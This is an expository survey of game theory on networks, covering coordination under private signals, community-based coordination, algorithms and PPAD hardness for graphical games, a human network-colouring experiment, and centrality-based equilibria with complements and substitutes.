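Each player receives one private signal, high or low, which matches the state with probability p = 0.8. Before acting, players learn the signals of everyone within r links, where r is the observation radius, and nobody lies. On a line with r = 50, a player sees 101 signals, including their own. If the state is high, about 81 will be high and 20 low, so the odds that the state is high are 4^61 to 1, or about 5 × 10^36 to 1.

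The player must also believe that its neighbours will take the risk, which depends on what they believe about their own neighbours. Rospuskova and colleagues define network q-belief level by level. A player has it at level 1 if it thinks the high state at least q likely. It has it at level n if it thinks it at least q likely that the state is high and that all its neighbours have it at level n − 1. In symbols, with H for the high state, N_i for the neighbours of player i, and B_i(E) for the event that i gives E a probability of at least q,

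C_i^n = B_i( H ∩ ⋂_{j ∈ N_i} C_j^(n−1) ),

starting from a level 0 that always holds. A player has network q-belief if it passes at every level. On the complete graph, where everybody is a neighbour, this is the common belief of Monderer and Samet. On other networks it is weaker, because each player's beliefs need to cover only its neighbours.

A player with network q-belief thinks there is at least a probability q that the state is high and all its neighbours have network q-belief too. If everybody takes the risk exactly when they have network q-belief, nobody gains by doing otherwise. No other equilibrium involves more risk-taking, so where network q-belief never arises, everybody plays safe.

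Whether it arises depends on the information boundary, meaning the signals that one player sees and its neighbour does not. On a line the boundary is a single signal, whatever the radius. Suppose the players are numbered along the line, the radius r is 50, and all 101 signals that player 0 sees are high, while the signals from player 51 onwards are all low. Player 1 sees 100 of the same high signals and one low signal, from player 51. Player 2 sees 99 high signals and two low ones, and so on up to player 101, who sees only low signals and plays safe.

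Player 100 sees all but one of player 101's signals, and even in the high state the missing one is low with probability 0.2. Player 100 therefore gives player 101 at most an 80 per cent chance of taking the risk, when it needs 90 per cent, and so plays safe. Player 99 has the same doubt about player 100, and the same reasoning applies to each player back to player 0, who plays safe despite seeing only good news. A larger radius lengthens the chain but leaves the doubt at each step at 20 per cent. The argument is the same as in the electronic mail game, with distance in place of the number of messages.

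The proof works on the line whenever q is greater than p. More generally, if some long path adds at most m new signals at each step, nobody takes the risk when q is greater than 1 − (1 − p)^m. For a strip of grid five players wide, with p = 0.8, that cutoff is 0.9997, so the result applies only if the loss from failure is extremely large. But one such path stops risk-taking on the whole network. If an endless line hangs off a grid and q is 0.9, the players on the line play safe, then the grid player next to them does, and then everybody else. This assumes that one safe neighbour makes the risky action fail. If players needed only most of their neighbours to take the risk with them, safe play might stop at the junction.

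On the grid itself, with r = 50, a player sees 5,101 signals, and each neighbour sees 101 that the player does not. The share of high signals among many is more predictable than any single signal. In the high state, the chance that fewer than 70 per cent of those 101 signals are high is at most 6 per cent. With r = 500, each neighbour sees 1,001 signals that the player does not, and the same chance is less than one in 10^12.

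Even when signals are predictable, a simple rule can fail. Suppose everybody took the risk whenever at least 70 per cent of the signals they saw were high. A player with exactly 70 per cent might notice that the signals its neighbour can't see are all high. The neighbour would then reach 70 per cent only if all the signals that it sees and the player doesn't were also high. The player would do better to play safe, its neighbours would have to allow for this, and the rule would break down.

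In the equilibrium that Rospuskova and colleagues construct, players follow a stricter rule. Each player checks every sizeable region within their view that some group of players all see, and takes the risk only if the share of high signals is large enough in all of them. When a player takes the risk, the part of a region that they share with a neighbour has already passed this test, so the neighbour's test can fail only if the part the player cannot see contains unusually few high signals. On the grid, when a large region extends beyond a player's view, the unseen part contains a number of signals proportional to the radius r. The chance that unusually few of them are high therefore falls exponentially as r grows, while the number of regions to check grows only like r^4. For any q below 1, once r is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which players almost always take the risk in the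 high state and almost never in the low one. Always playing safe is also an equilibrium, and the theorem does not address which equilibrium players would reach.

The result holds on higher-dimensional grids and on other networks with similar geometry, but there are networks that neither theorem covers. Cripps, Ely, Mailath and Samuelson showed in 2008 that if people all learn the state from private signals collected over time, and the signals take finitely many values, the state becomes nearly common knowledge. On a network, by contrast, players can all learn the state and still lack the shared confidence to act on it.

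### Leaders and communities

Players on a line may never take the risk together, yet they can agree almost perfectly on which side of the road to drive. Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz (2026), in *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks*, study this kind of pure coordination, in which there is no state to learn and neither action is better in itself. A player loses 2 for each neighbour that chooses differently. Always choosing the same side would make the problem trivial, so they consider strategies that treat the two actions alike, with each player choosing each action with probability one half. Before choosing, players can send private messages to anybody within r links.

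With r = 50, the line can be divided into communities of 101 players. The player in the middle of each community tosses a coin and privately tells the other members the result, and all of them follow it. One link in 101 crosses a border, and the two players on it disagree half the time, so about one link in 200 ends in a mismatch. Players at the border have no reason to deviate, because they know what their neighbour inside the community will do and can only guess about the one outside. Players more than 2r links apart have no source of information in common, so perfect agreement is impossible. Hutchcroft and colleagues prove that on a long ring, no scheme that treats the actions alike does better than this one. On the grid, communities of 51 by 51 players leave about one link in 100 mismatched.

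The method works on any network that splits into communities with few links between them. Hutchcroft and colleagues call a finite network (ε, r)-amenable if its players can be divided into connected communities, each with a member who is within r links of all the others, so that at most a share ε of all links runs between communities. Leaders can then keep the expected share of mismatched links to ε/2 or less. Rings and grids qualify for any ε once r is large enough, and so do planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing links, if no player has too many neighbours.

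A binary tree, where each player has two others below it, has no such communities. Its top ten levels contain 1,023 players and have 1,024 links to the eleventh level. Every other finite community in the tree also has at least as many outgoing links as members. Random networks whose players have more than one neighbour on average, and many small-world networks, also lack such communities. So do expanders, which are sparse graphs in which every group of up to half the nodes has many links to the outside.

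On non-amenable networks, no other scheme that treats the actions alike can replace the leaders. If players using such a scheme achieve an expected mismatch share of ε/2, the network must be (√(8ε), r)-amenable. The proof uses the players' behaviour to group them into communities. Each player's action depends on random choices made within r links, and the Shapley value, a rule for dividing credit among contributors, measures how much each of those players influenced it. If two neighbours nearly always agree, any given player must have nearly the same influence on both. Each player then draws a leader at random in proportion to influence, and the draws are correlated so that neighbours usually draw the same one. Players with the same leader form a community, and few links run between communities.

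The proof does not depend on incentives, so even players following a planner's orders could not do well on such a network. But the bound is loose. If the best division into communities cuts 40 per cent of links, leaders produce a mismatch share of 20 per cent, while the theorem rules out only shares below 1 per cent. It is not known whether leaders are always the best method.

On networks that look the same from every position, players can agree on the communities by drawing the borders themselves through random public messages, though this requires a communication radius four times as large and produces somewhat more mismatches. A leader can still be effective when its messages are public, although players at a border may be tempted to follow the leader of a neighbouring community. To prevent this, Hutchcroft and colleagues expel anyone with more neighbours outside the community than inside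 it, and repeat until no remaining member has a reason to defect.

With a radius of 50, p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, the two games compare as follows:

| Network | Signals a player sees | Signals only its neighbour sees | Risky action | Mismatches in pure coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 101 | 1 | never taken, at any radius | about 1 link in 200 |
| Square grid | 5,101 | 101 | taken in some equilibria once the radius is large enough | about 1 link in 100 |
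| Binary tree | about 3 × 10^15 | about 10^15 | covered by neither theorem | a substantial share at any radius |

On a line, neighbours have almost the same view. In pure coordination this helps, because each border breaks only one link, and a mismatch there doesn't change anyone else's choice. In the risky game, doubt spreads inward from the border. A player at the edge of a community who is unsure of the neighbour across the border plays safe, so the next player inside has a neighbour who plays safe and does the same, and so on through the community. Only near-certainty about the neighbour across the border could prevent this, and neither player can have it when a single signal separates their views. The grid does well in both games because its information boundaries grow with the radius, which makes neighbours predictable, and the area of a community grows with the square of the radius,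 which keeps the share of broken links small.

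## Graphical games from 2001: finding equilibria by passing messages along links

In the standards game, two equilibria are easy to see, with all firms on A or all on B. If each link instead has its own payoffs, so that firm 1 wants to match firm 2, firm 2 wants to differ from firm 3, and so on, equilibria are hard to see even with six firms. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, choosing each action with some probability. His proof gives no practical way to find one. From the late 1990s, computer scientists asked how long the search must take, and whether it is shorter when each player has few neighbours.

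### Writing the game down

The usual description of a game lists every player's payoff under every combination of actions. With 20 players and two actions each, that takes 20 × 2^20 = 20,971,520 numbers. *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2001) introduced graphical games, in which a player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours on the interaction graph. Each player's payoff table then covers only its own neighbourhood, so a two-action game with n players, each with at most d neighbours, needs at most n × 2^(d+1) numbers instead of n × 2^n. For 20 players on a ring, that is 20 × 8 = 160.

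| Graph | Numbers needed with 6 players | Numbers needed with 20 players |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 48 | 160 |
| Star | 84 | 1,048,652 |
| Complete | 384 | 20,971,520 |

The star has few links but needs a huge table for its hub, whose payoff may depend on every combination of the leaves' actions. A polymatrix game avoids this table because each player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from separate two-player games with each neighbor. The standards game is a polymatrix game. It needs only eight numbers per link, so with 20 players the star needs 152 and the complete graph 1,520.

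### From the leaves to the root and back

Kearns, Littman and Singh found an algorithm, TreeNash, for graphs that are trees, meaning connected graphs without cycles. The branches hanging from a player V affect each other only through V, so once V's strategy is fixed, each branch can be solved separately.

The algorithm starts by making any one player the root. Every other player sends a table to its only neighbour in the direction of the root. The table from U to V has an entry for each pair (v, u) of mixed strategies for V and U. The entry is 1 if, when V plays v, the players in U's branch have an equilibrium among themselves in which U plays u, and 0 otherwise.

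1. A leaf U has no branch behind it, so its entry for (v, u) is 1 exactly when u is a best response to v.
2. An inner player V has received tables from its outer neighbours U₁ to U_k and must send one to W, its neighbour towards the root. It enters 1 for (w, v) if it can find strategies u₁ to u_k such that each incoming table has a 1 at (v, u_i), and v is a best response to w and all the u_i together. V keeps a list of these combinations, called witnesses.
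3. The root does the same without a W, and keeps every strategy z that has a witness. Nash's theorem guarantees at least one.
4. The root picks one such z and a witness for it, and tells each neighbour which strategy to play. Each neighbour looks up a witness for its own entry and passes the instructions outwards until they reach the leaves.

The six-firm star is a tree, so the algorithm works on the standards game there. Let the hub be the root, and let v be its probability of choosing B. A leaf's best response is A if v is below 5/12 and B if it is above. At 5/12, the leaf is indifferent and may do anything. All five leaves send this same table to the hub. If v lies strictly between 0 and 5/12, every leaf chooses A, and the hub should then choose A for certain, so v has no witness. The same reasoning excludes every v strictly between 5/12 and 1, leaving only 0, 5/12 and 1.

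If v = 0, the hub tells everyone to play A, and if v = 1, it tells everyone to play B. If v = 5/12, the hub is willing to randomise only if the leaves' probabilities of choosing B average 5/12. All five leaves might use 5/12, or two might choose B for certain, two A for certain and the fifth B with probability 1/12. The star has infinitely many such mixed equilibria, in addition to the two in which everyone plays the same action, and the tables and witness lists contain all of them.

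### Approximate and exact answers

Probabilities can take infinitely many values, so a computer can't store these tables entry by entry. The approximate version of the algorithm allows only probabilities that are multiples of a small step τ, and enters 1 whenever nobody could gain more than ε by switching. If τ is 0.01, a table has 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries. With ε = 0.05, the leaves may do anything when v is between 0.38 and 0.45, rather than only when v is exactly 5/12.

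Kearns (2007), in *Graphical Games*, shows that rounding every probability in an equilibrium to the nearest multiple of τ lets a player with at most d neighbours gain no more than dτ by switching strategies. So τ has to shrink as the number of neighbours grows, but not as the number of players grows. For a fixed ε, as *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* (2014) notes, the running time is proportional to the number of players but rises steeply with the size of the neighbourhoods. Since the tables include an approximation to every exact equilibrium, the algorithm can also look for the one with the highest total payoff.

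In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain much by changing only their own strategy, but the strategies may be far from any exact equilibrium. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) gives an example that is far from the game's only exact equilibrium.

The exact version stores each table as a set of rectangles in the square of possible pairs (v, u). A leaf's table needs at most three rectangles, but the number can multiply at each step towards the root. The upper bound is 3^n for n players, or about 3.5 billion for 20 players, so the running time is exponential in the worst case.

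Littman, Kearns and Singh soon published a modified algorithm that they believed found one exact equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg (2006), in *Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games on Trees Revisited*, showed that its output is not always an equilibrium. Their version of the original algorithm finds all equilibria in quadratic time if the players are linked in a line, and in polynomial time if nobody has more than two neighbours, which includes the ring. On general trees it can take exponential time. An earlier report by Elkind and colleagues states that any two-pass algorithm of the same type can take exponential time on trees, even if every player has few neighbours. Kearns summarises the finding as a proof that no two-pass algorithm can compute an exact equilibrium, which is stronger than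 what Elkind and colleagues claim. The 2001 result for approximate equilibria was unaffected.

### What cycles break

On a ring, fixing one player's strategy doesn't separate its two neighbours, because they still affect each other through the rest of the ring. Each table may therefore be correct for its own link even though no set of strategies satisfies all the tables at once.

A ring of three players shows this. Each player chooses 0 or 1 and wants to differ from the player on its left. No combination of definite choices is an equilibrium, because at least one player must match its left-hand neighbour. But choosing 0 when the player on the left chooses 1 is a best response, so checking each neighbourhood separately leaves such entries in the tables. The only equilibrium is for all three to toss a fair coin.

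Ortiz and Kearns developed NashProp for arbitrary graphs. Every player treats each neighbour in turn as if it were nearer the root and sends it a table. All entries start at 1, and the algorithm changes an entry to 0 when it violates a best-response condition. The tables settle in polynomial time, but they contain all the approximate equilibria and possibly other combinations too. A second phase has to search the tables for an equilibrium, which can take very long.

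Kearns, Littman and Singh suggested merging players until the graph becomes a tree. The ring of 20 becomes a line, with players 1 and 11 alone at the ends and the others merged in pairs (2 with 20, 3 with 19, and so on up to 10 with 12). Each pair acts as one player with four actions, and its members must also best-respond to each other. On a ten-by-ten grid, merging whole rows produces players with 2^10 = 1,024 actions, and on the complete graph all players merge into one.

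Running time depends on the number of neighbours as well as on the cycles. In *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*, Lampis and Lu (2026) studied equilibria in which nobody randomises. The running time of their main algorithm for graphs that resemble a line grows as α^(⌊Δ/2 + 1⌋ × pw), where α is the number of actions, Δ the largest degree and pw the pathwidth, which is 1 for a line and 2 for a ring. With two actions on a ring, this factor is 2^4 = 16. They also proved that a faster dependence on pathwidth would refute a standard hypothesis in complexity theory.

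### Why nobody expects a fast general method

An equilibrium always exists, and the difficulty is finding it. Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD for problems of this type. Most theory about hard problems instead concerns questions whose answer may be no, such as whether three colours are enough for a given map.

PPAD contains the search problems that a fast procedure can translate into a problem called End-of-Line. Imagine a building with 2^100 rooms, each with at most one door in and at most one door out. A short program computes, for any room, which rooms come before and after it. The task is to find a dead end, starting from a room with a door out but no door in. Following the doors must eventually lead to one, because there are finitely many rooms and returning to an earlier room would require an extra door into it. But this may take an astronomical number of steps, and nobody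 knows a shortcut that works for all such buildings.

In 2006, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding equilibria in graphical games is PPAD-complete, which means that the problem belongs to the class PPAD and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. They built games that work like electronic circuits. One player's probability of choosing an action represents a number, and the payoffs force it to equal, for instance, the sum of two neighbours' numbers. An equilibrium of the whole network encodes a solution to the PPAD problem from which the game was built. Chen, Deng and Teng extended the hardness result to ordinary two-player games.

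According to *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* (2008), finding an equilibrium can be hard even when each player has three neighbours and two actions, payoffs are 0, 1 or 2, and small errors are allowed. Exact equilibria can also be hard to find on trees. In *Path Polymatrix Games Are PPAD-Hard*, Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2020) proved hardness for trees with up to 20 actions per player, and for players in a line with up to 400. Their result does not cover trees with two actions. *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations* (Ortiz and Irfan, 2016) gives efficient algorithms for approximate equilibria on trees with any bounded number of actions.

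On general graphs, allowing larger errors does little to make equilibria easier to find. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and every player chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, each earns the average of what its two actions pay. The error, meaning the most any player could gain by switching, is then at most 1/2. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022) proved in *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* that guaranteeing any constant error below 1/2 is PPAD-complete, so no fast method can do this in the worst case unless every PPAD problem can be solved quickly.

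Work in 2026 has strengthened these results. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani reported that polymatrix games with two actions were hard at an error of 1/48. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) cites a result that they are hard for every constant error below 1/12, even with at most three neighbours. In *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that if End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time, then for any error below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time method works. This also rules out the fast method with error 1/2 that Deligkas and colleagues had conjectured for graphical games with few neighbours and many actions.

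Deng and colleagues also cite an OpenAI preprint that reports a proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. If the conjecture holds, even finding strategies that nearly satisfy all but a small fraction of players is PPAD-hard. Other preprints, from OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude, report refutations of a related assumption about the logic problem 3-SAT, but Deng and colleagues note that the reported savings are too small to directly contradict the assumption about End-of-Line. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) relies on a combined conjecture that solving some polymatrix games with m players on each side, three neighbours and two actions takes time that grows almost like 2^m.

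These results also apply to learning, because players who adjust step by step are carrying out a computation. If some simple rule led players to an equilibrium of every game in a reasonable number of steps, a computer could simulate them and solve every PPAD problem quickly. So nobody expects a learning rule that is both simple and fast in all games. By this argument, a rule that always succeeds could still exist if it took exponentially many steps. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, note that nobody has found such a rule whose steps are easy to compute, and conjecture that if one exists, all PPAD problems are easy. They have proved this only for particular kinds of rule.

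These results concern the worst case. The six firms choosing standards can easily find an equilibrium, and best responses alone can lead them to one.

### Games that stay easy

A correlated equilibrium requires less than a Nash equilibrium. A trusted party draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player its own part, and nobody gains by disobeying. A traffic light does this for two drivers at a crossing. Such a distribution can be unwieldy, because for 20 players with two actions it may need more than a million probabilities. Kakade, Kearns and colleagues (2003), in *Correlated Equilibria in Graphical Games*, proved that the graph keeps it small. For every correlated equilibrium there is another with the same expected payoffs and the form

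P(a) = (1/Z) × ψ₁(a_N(1)) × … × ψ_n(a_N(n)),

where a_N(i) stands for the actions of player i and its neighbours, each ψ_i is a table of non-negative numbers, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. On the ring of 20 this takes 160 numbers. It also means that distant players need no direct coordination. Once the actions of players 1, 2, 11 and 12 are known, those of players 3 to 10 carry no further information about those of players 13 to 20.

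On trees, a linear program (a problem of maximising a sum under linear constraints, for which fast methods exist) finds the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. For 20 players in a line, the program has 152 variables. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, gave polynomial-time algorithms for finding a correlated equilibrium in graphical and polymatrix games without requiring a tree. Kearns notes that several natural learning rules based on regret also converge to correlated equilibria.

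Restricting the payoffs can make Nash equilibria easy to find even when the graph has any number of cycles. Cai and Daskalakis proved this for polymatrix games in which every link is a zero-sum game, so that one player wins what the other loses. Let w_i be a number at least as large as what each of player i's actions would earn against the others' strategies. Minimising the sum of the w_i over all strategies is a linear program, because payoffs add up over links. Since w_i can't be less than what player i actually earns, and all earnings together come to zero, the sum can't fall below zero. It reaches zero at a Nash equilibrium, because everyone already earns as much as their best action would. Conversely, if the sum is zero, nobody has a better action, so the strategies form an equilibrium. The three players who each want to differ from their left-hand neighbour are not in this class, because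 the left-hand neighbour doesn't lose what the other gains.

### Students colouring a network

People can sometimes solve problems of this kind together while each sees only a small part. Kearns, Suri and Montfort (2006), in *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*, tested this with 55 students in two sessions. In each trial, 38 of them each controlled one node of a network and tried to choose a colour that none of their neighbours had. They had only as many colours as the network required, could change colour at any time and had five minutes. In one session everybody was paid $5 if the whole network was coloured without conflicts, while in the other each student was paid $5 for having no conflicts with neighbours, which makes the task a graphical game.

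The students solved 31 of the 38 trials, half of them within 44 seconds. Four of the six networks were built on a ring. One was the plain ring, two had extra random links, and in the "leader" ring two players had very many links. The other two networks grew by preferential attachment, in which newcomers tend to link to players who already have many links.

| Network | Colours | Average distance in links | Average time in seconds (unsolved trials count as 300) | Solved | Colour changes by a simple program |
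|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 9.76 | 144 | 5 of 6 | 378 |
| Ring with 5 extra links | 2 | 5.63 | 121 | 7 of 7 | 687 |
| Ring with 20 extra links | 2 | 3.34 | 66 | 6 of 6 | 8,265 |
| Leader ring | 2 | 2.31 | 41 | 7 of 7 | 8,797 |
| Preferential attachment, 2 links per newcomer | 3 | 2.63 | 220 | 2 of 6 | 1,744 |
| Preferential attachment, 3 links per newcomer | 4 | 2.08 | 155 | 4 of 6 | 4,703 |

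Extra links on the ring give each student more neighbours' colours to avoid, but also shorten the distance a conflict has to travel before it meets another and disappears. The order of difficulty on the ring-based networks was reversed for the program, which picks a player with a conflict at random and recolours it.

The trials also varied what students could see while the interaction graph stayed the same. Some saw only their neighbours' colours, some also saw how many links each neighbour had, and some saw the whole network. More information shortened the trials on the ring-based networks, which have only two correct colourings. Students with a local view often moved towards one colouring and then back towards the other, while those who saw the whole network quickly settled on one. But trials on the preferential-attachment networks took longer when students had more information. Students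 solved six of the eight trials with a local view and none of the four in which they saw the whole network. Kearns, Suri and Montfort suggest that the display may have overloaded students, or that watching distant activity distracted them from their own conflicts, but they did not test either explanation.

There were only four trials, and the preferential-attachment networks differed in more than shape because they also needed more colours. Somebody who knew the order in which the players were added could have coloured these networks easily by following it, because each newcomer joined with only two links and so always had a third colour free, but the students had no common order to follow. Many reported creating a conflict on purpose to break a deadlock, and the logs contain 181 such moves. These moves had much the same role as the random mistakes in the models of the 1990s.

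## When everyone knows the network, 2006 to 2026: centrality, eigenvalues and stable equilibria

The students had to find a colouring by trial and error, because each could pick only one of a few colours. Many decisions concern amounts instead, such as how long to study or how much to spend on research. If players' best amounts rise or fall in proportion to their neighbours' amounts, someone who knows the whole network can often calculate the equilibrium with simple algebra.

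### Choosing an amount

Let x_i be player i's effort, which can't be negative. With complements, suppose that the payoff is

x_i − ½x_i² + δ x_i Σ_j g_ij x_j,

and with substitutes the same with a minus sign before δ. The first two terms make each extra bit of effort less worthwhile than the last. The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a neighbour's effort raises or lowers the return on the player's own. Setting the derivative with respect to x_i to zero gives the best responses:

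- complements: x_i = 1 + δ Σ_j g_ij x_j
- substitutes: x_i = max(0, 1 − δ Σ_j g_ij x_j)

A player without neighbours chooses 1 in both cases. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, derive the substitutes rule for people who benefit from their neighbours' public goods, people harmed by their neighbours' activity, and firms that sell similar products.

### Complements and the counting of walks

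With complements, an equilibrium solves x = e + δGx, where e is a list of ones. Replacing the x on the right by e + δGx, again and again, gives

x = e + δGe + δ²G²e + δ³G³e + …

The ith entry of G^k e is the number of walks of k links that start at player i, including walks that go back over the same link. A player's effort therefore equals the total weight of the walks that start at that player, where a walk of length k has weight δ^k. Sociologists already used such counts. Katz introduced one in 1953 as a measure of status, and Bonacich proposed another in 1987 as a measure of influence or power, so economists call the result Katz-Bonacich centrality. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006) proved in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Player* that equilibrium effort is proportional to it.

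On the six-player star with δ = 0.2, the hub has one walk of length 0, five of length 1, five of length 2 (out to a leaf and back), 25 of length 3, and so on. The weighted sum 1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.04 + … is 2.5. The same count for a leaf gives 1.5. These actions are best responses to each other, since the hub's best response to leaves choosing 1.5 is 1 + 0.2 × 5 × 1.5 = 2.5, and a leaf's best response to the hub choosing 2.5 is 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.5. In general, the hub chooses (1 + 5δ)/(1 − 5δ²) and each leaf chooses (1 + δ)/(1 − 5δ²).

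At δ = 0.4 the hub's effort is 15 and each leaf's is 7, but there is no equilibrium once δ reaches 1/√5, or about 0.447. If all five leaves raise their effort by 1, the hub raises its own by 5δ, which leads each leaf to add another 5δ². When 5δ² is 1 or more, this feedback never dies away. On any network the limit on δ is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of G. It is 0.5 for the ring, 0.447 for the star and 0.2 for the complete graph.

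In the game that Ballester and colleagues analysed, each player's effort also reduces everybody else's return. Their standard application is crime, where having friends who offend makes offending easier but more crime overall leaves less to gain. If each unit of total effort lowers everybody's return by 0.1, efforts in the star at δ = 0.2 halve to 1.25 at the centre and 0.75 for the other players. The competition scales everybody down by the same factor, so each player's share of the total still depends only on centrality.

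Ballester and colleagues used this result to find the key player, the person a planner should remove from a network to reduce total effort the most. Removing someone takes away that person's effort and all the walks between other people that pass through them. The total loss is b_i²/m_ii, where b_i is the player's centrality and m_ii is the part of it that comes from walks ending back at the player. For the star's hub at δ = 0.2, this is 2.5²/1.25 = 5. Without the hub, the five leaves choose 1 each, so total effort falls from 10 to 5. Removing a leaf lowers the total by only 2.1.

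The key player is not always the most active one. In an example by Ballester and colleagues, player 1 connects two groups of five. Everyone knows everyone else in their own group, and player 1 has links to two members of each. At δ = 0.2, each of these four members chooses 9.2 and player 1 only 8.3, but removing player 1 lowers the total by 41.7, while removing one of the four lowers it by 40.3. At δ = 0.1, long walks count for less, and removing player 1 lowers the total by 2.9, less than the 3.3 from removing one of the four. A planner who knows the network but misjudges δ may therefore remove the wrong person.

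### Substitutes and the lowest eigenvalue

In 2007, Bramoullé and Kranton studied local public goods with δ = 1, where a player wants one unit in total from itself and its neighbours. They found equilibria in which specialists provide a full unit and free riders provide nothing. Specialists are never neighbours, like the buyers of the book that is easy to lend.

On the star, either the hub or the five leaves can be the specialists, but only the equilibrium with the leaves as specialists survives small mistakes. If the hub is the specialist and contributes 0.9 instead of 1, each leaf makes up the missing 0.1. The hub now gets 0.5 from the leaves and cuts its own effort to 0.5. The leaves then raise theirs to 0.5, which gives the hub 2.5, so it stops contributing and each leaf ends up providing a full unit.

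Bramoullé and colleagues extended the analysis to every δ between 0 and 1 with the help of a single function,

V(x) = Σ_i x_i − ½ Σ_i x_i² − δ Σ_links x_i x_j,

where the last sum has one term for each link. If one player alone changes its effort, V changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Game theorists call such a function a potential. Each best response is a step uphill on V, and at an equilibrium nobody can climb further alone. If V has the shape of a dome, it has only one such point. In matrix form, the curved part of V is −½xᵀ(I + δG)x, where I is the identity matrix, so V is a dome when every eigenvalue of I + δG is positive. The lowest of them is 1 + δλ_min, where λ_min is the lowest eigenvalue of G. The equilibrium is therefore unique whenever

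δ < 1/|λ_min|.

The following table compares the two kinds of game on the three graphs, with efforts at δ = 0.1.

| Graph | Effort with complements | Effort with substitutes | Limit on δ with complements | Limit on δ with substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Star | hub 1.58, leaves 1.16 | hub 0.53, leaves 0.95 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| Complete | 2 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 1 |

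Bramoullé and colleagues connect the lowest eigenvalue with how nearly a network divides into two sides that have links only to each other. When one side does more, the other does less, which leads the first side to do more still. On the ring with δ = 0.6, everybody choosing 0.45 is an equilibrium. But if every second player does 0.01 more, the others cut back by 0.012, the first three then raise their increase to 0.0144, and the gap widens until three players choose 1 and three choose 0. With δ = 0.4, the same disturbance shrinks from 0.01 to 0.008 to 0.0064. Although the six players on the ring have identical payoffs and positions, they don't all choose the same amount in any stable equilibrium when δ is above 0.5. The complete graph has no such division into two sides, and its equilibrium stays unique up to δ = 1.

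The condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. On the star, the hub stops contributing at δ = 0.2, because the five leaves then give it everything it wants. The leaves choose 1 each, and this remains the only equilibrium until δ reaches 1, well past the condition's limit of 0.447. On a line of four players, further equilibria appear exactly at the condition's limit, 0.618.

Firms that can learn from each other's experiments have a reason to let others pay for them. Bramoullé and colleagues found that when firms have many distant links, the lowest eigenvalue is large in absolute value and only a few firms experiment in any stable equilibrium. When links are mostly local, there can be clusters in which every firm does some research. In their model of crime, harsher punishment lowers offending in general but makes criminal friends more valuable. A group with many internal links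 and few to outsiders can then become a gang whose members offend more than before, even though total crime falls.

### A unique equilibrium that players never reach

Under complete information, players could calculate the equilibrium and choose it at once. Players who only respond to their neighbours' last choices need much less information, but they may not reach the equilibrium. On the complete graph with six players, substitutes and δ = 0.5, the unique equilibrium is for everyone to choose 1/3.5, or about 0.29. If all six start at 0 and respond simultaneously, each sees no effort from its neighbours and chooses 1. Each then sees five neighbours choosing 1, which is more than it needs, and returns to 0, so they alternate between 0 and 1 for ever.

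If they take turns, and each sees the moves made before its own, they settle down:

| Round | All at once | One at a time, players 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 1 | 1, 0.50, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06, 0.03 |
| 2 | all 0 | 0.52, 0.51, 0.38, 0.25, 0.16, 0.09 |
| 3 | all 1 | 0.30, 0.41, 0.39, 0.32, 0.24, 0.17 |
| 4 | all 0 | 0.24, 0.32, 0.36, 0.34, 0.29, 0.23 |

The potential explains the difference. A player who moves alone by an amount d raises V by at least d²/2. V can't rise above its peak, here 0.857, so the moves must shrink toward zero, and they can only stop where nobody wants to move. With simultaneous moves, each player makes a move that would raise V if the others stood still. When all six jump from 0 to 1, V falls from 0 to −4.5, and when they jump back, it returns to 0.

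Simultaneous responses always settle if δ is below 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, even with substitutes. For the complete graph that limit is 0.2. Between 0.2 and 1 the equilibrium is unique, but whether players reach it depends on how they adjust. They can also escape the cycle by moving only part of the way to their best response each time. If all six move halfway, they choose 0.5, 0.25, 0.31 and 0.27, approaching 0.29.

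### What variational inequalities add

A potential exists only if players affect each other symmetrically. If player 1 influences player 2 but not the reverse, there is in general no single hill for them to climb. Parise and Ozdaglar therefore worked with a tool that doesn't need one. Let F_i(x) be the rate at which player i's cost (its payoff with the sign reversed) rises with its own effort, and let F(x) be the list of these rates. When each player's cost curves upwards in its own effort, the efforts x* form an equilibrium exactly if

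F(x*) · (x − x*) ≥ 0 for every feasible x.

Mathematicians call this a variational inequality. It means no player can lower its cost by a small move in any allowed direction.

The equilibrium is unique if F is strongly monotone, meaning that (F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) is at least a positive constant times the squared distance between x and y. If x and y are both equilibria, the inequality for each holds at the other. Adding the two gives (F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≤ 0, which strong monotonicity allows only if x = y. In the game with substitutes, F(x) = x + δGx − e, and on a symmetric network this is strongly monotone exactly when δ < 1/|λ_min|, as before.

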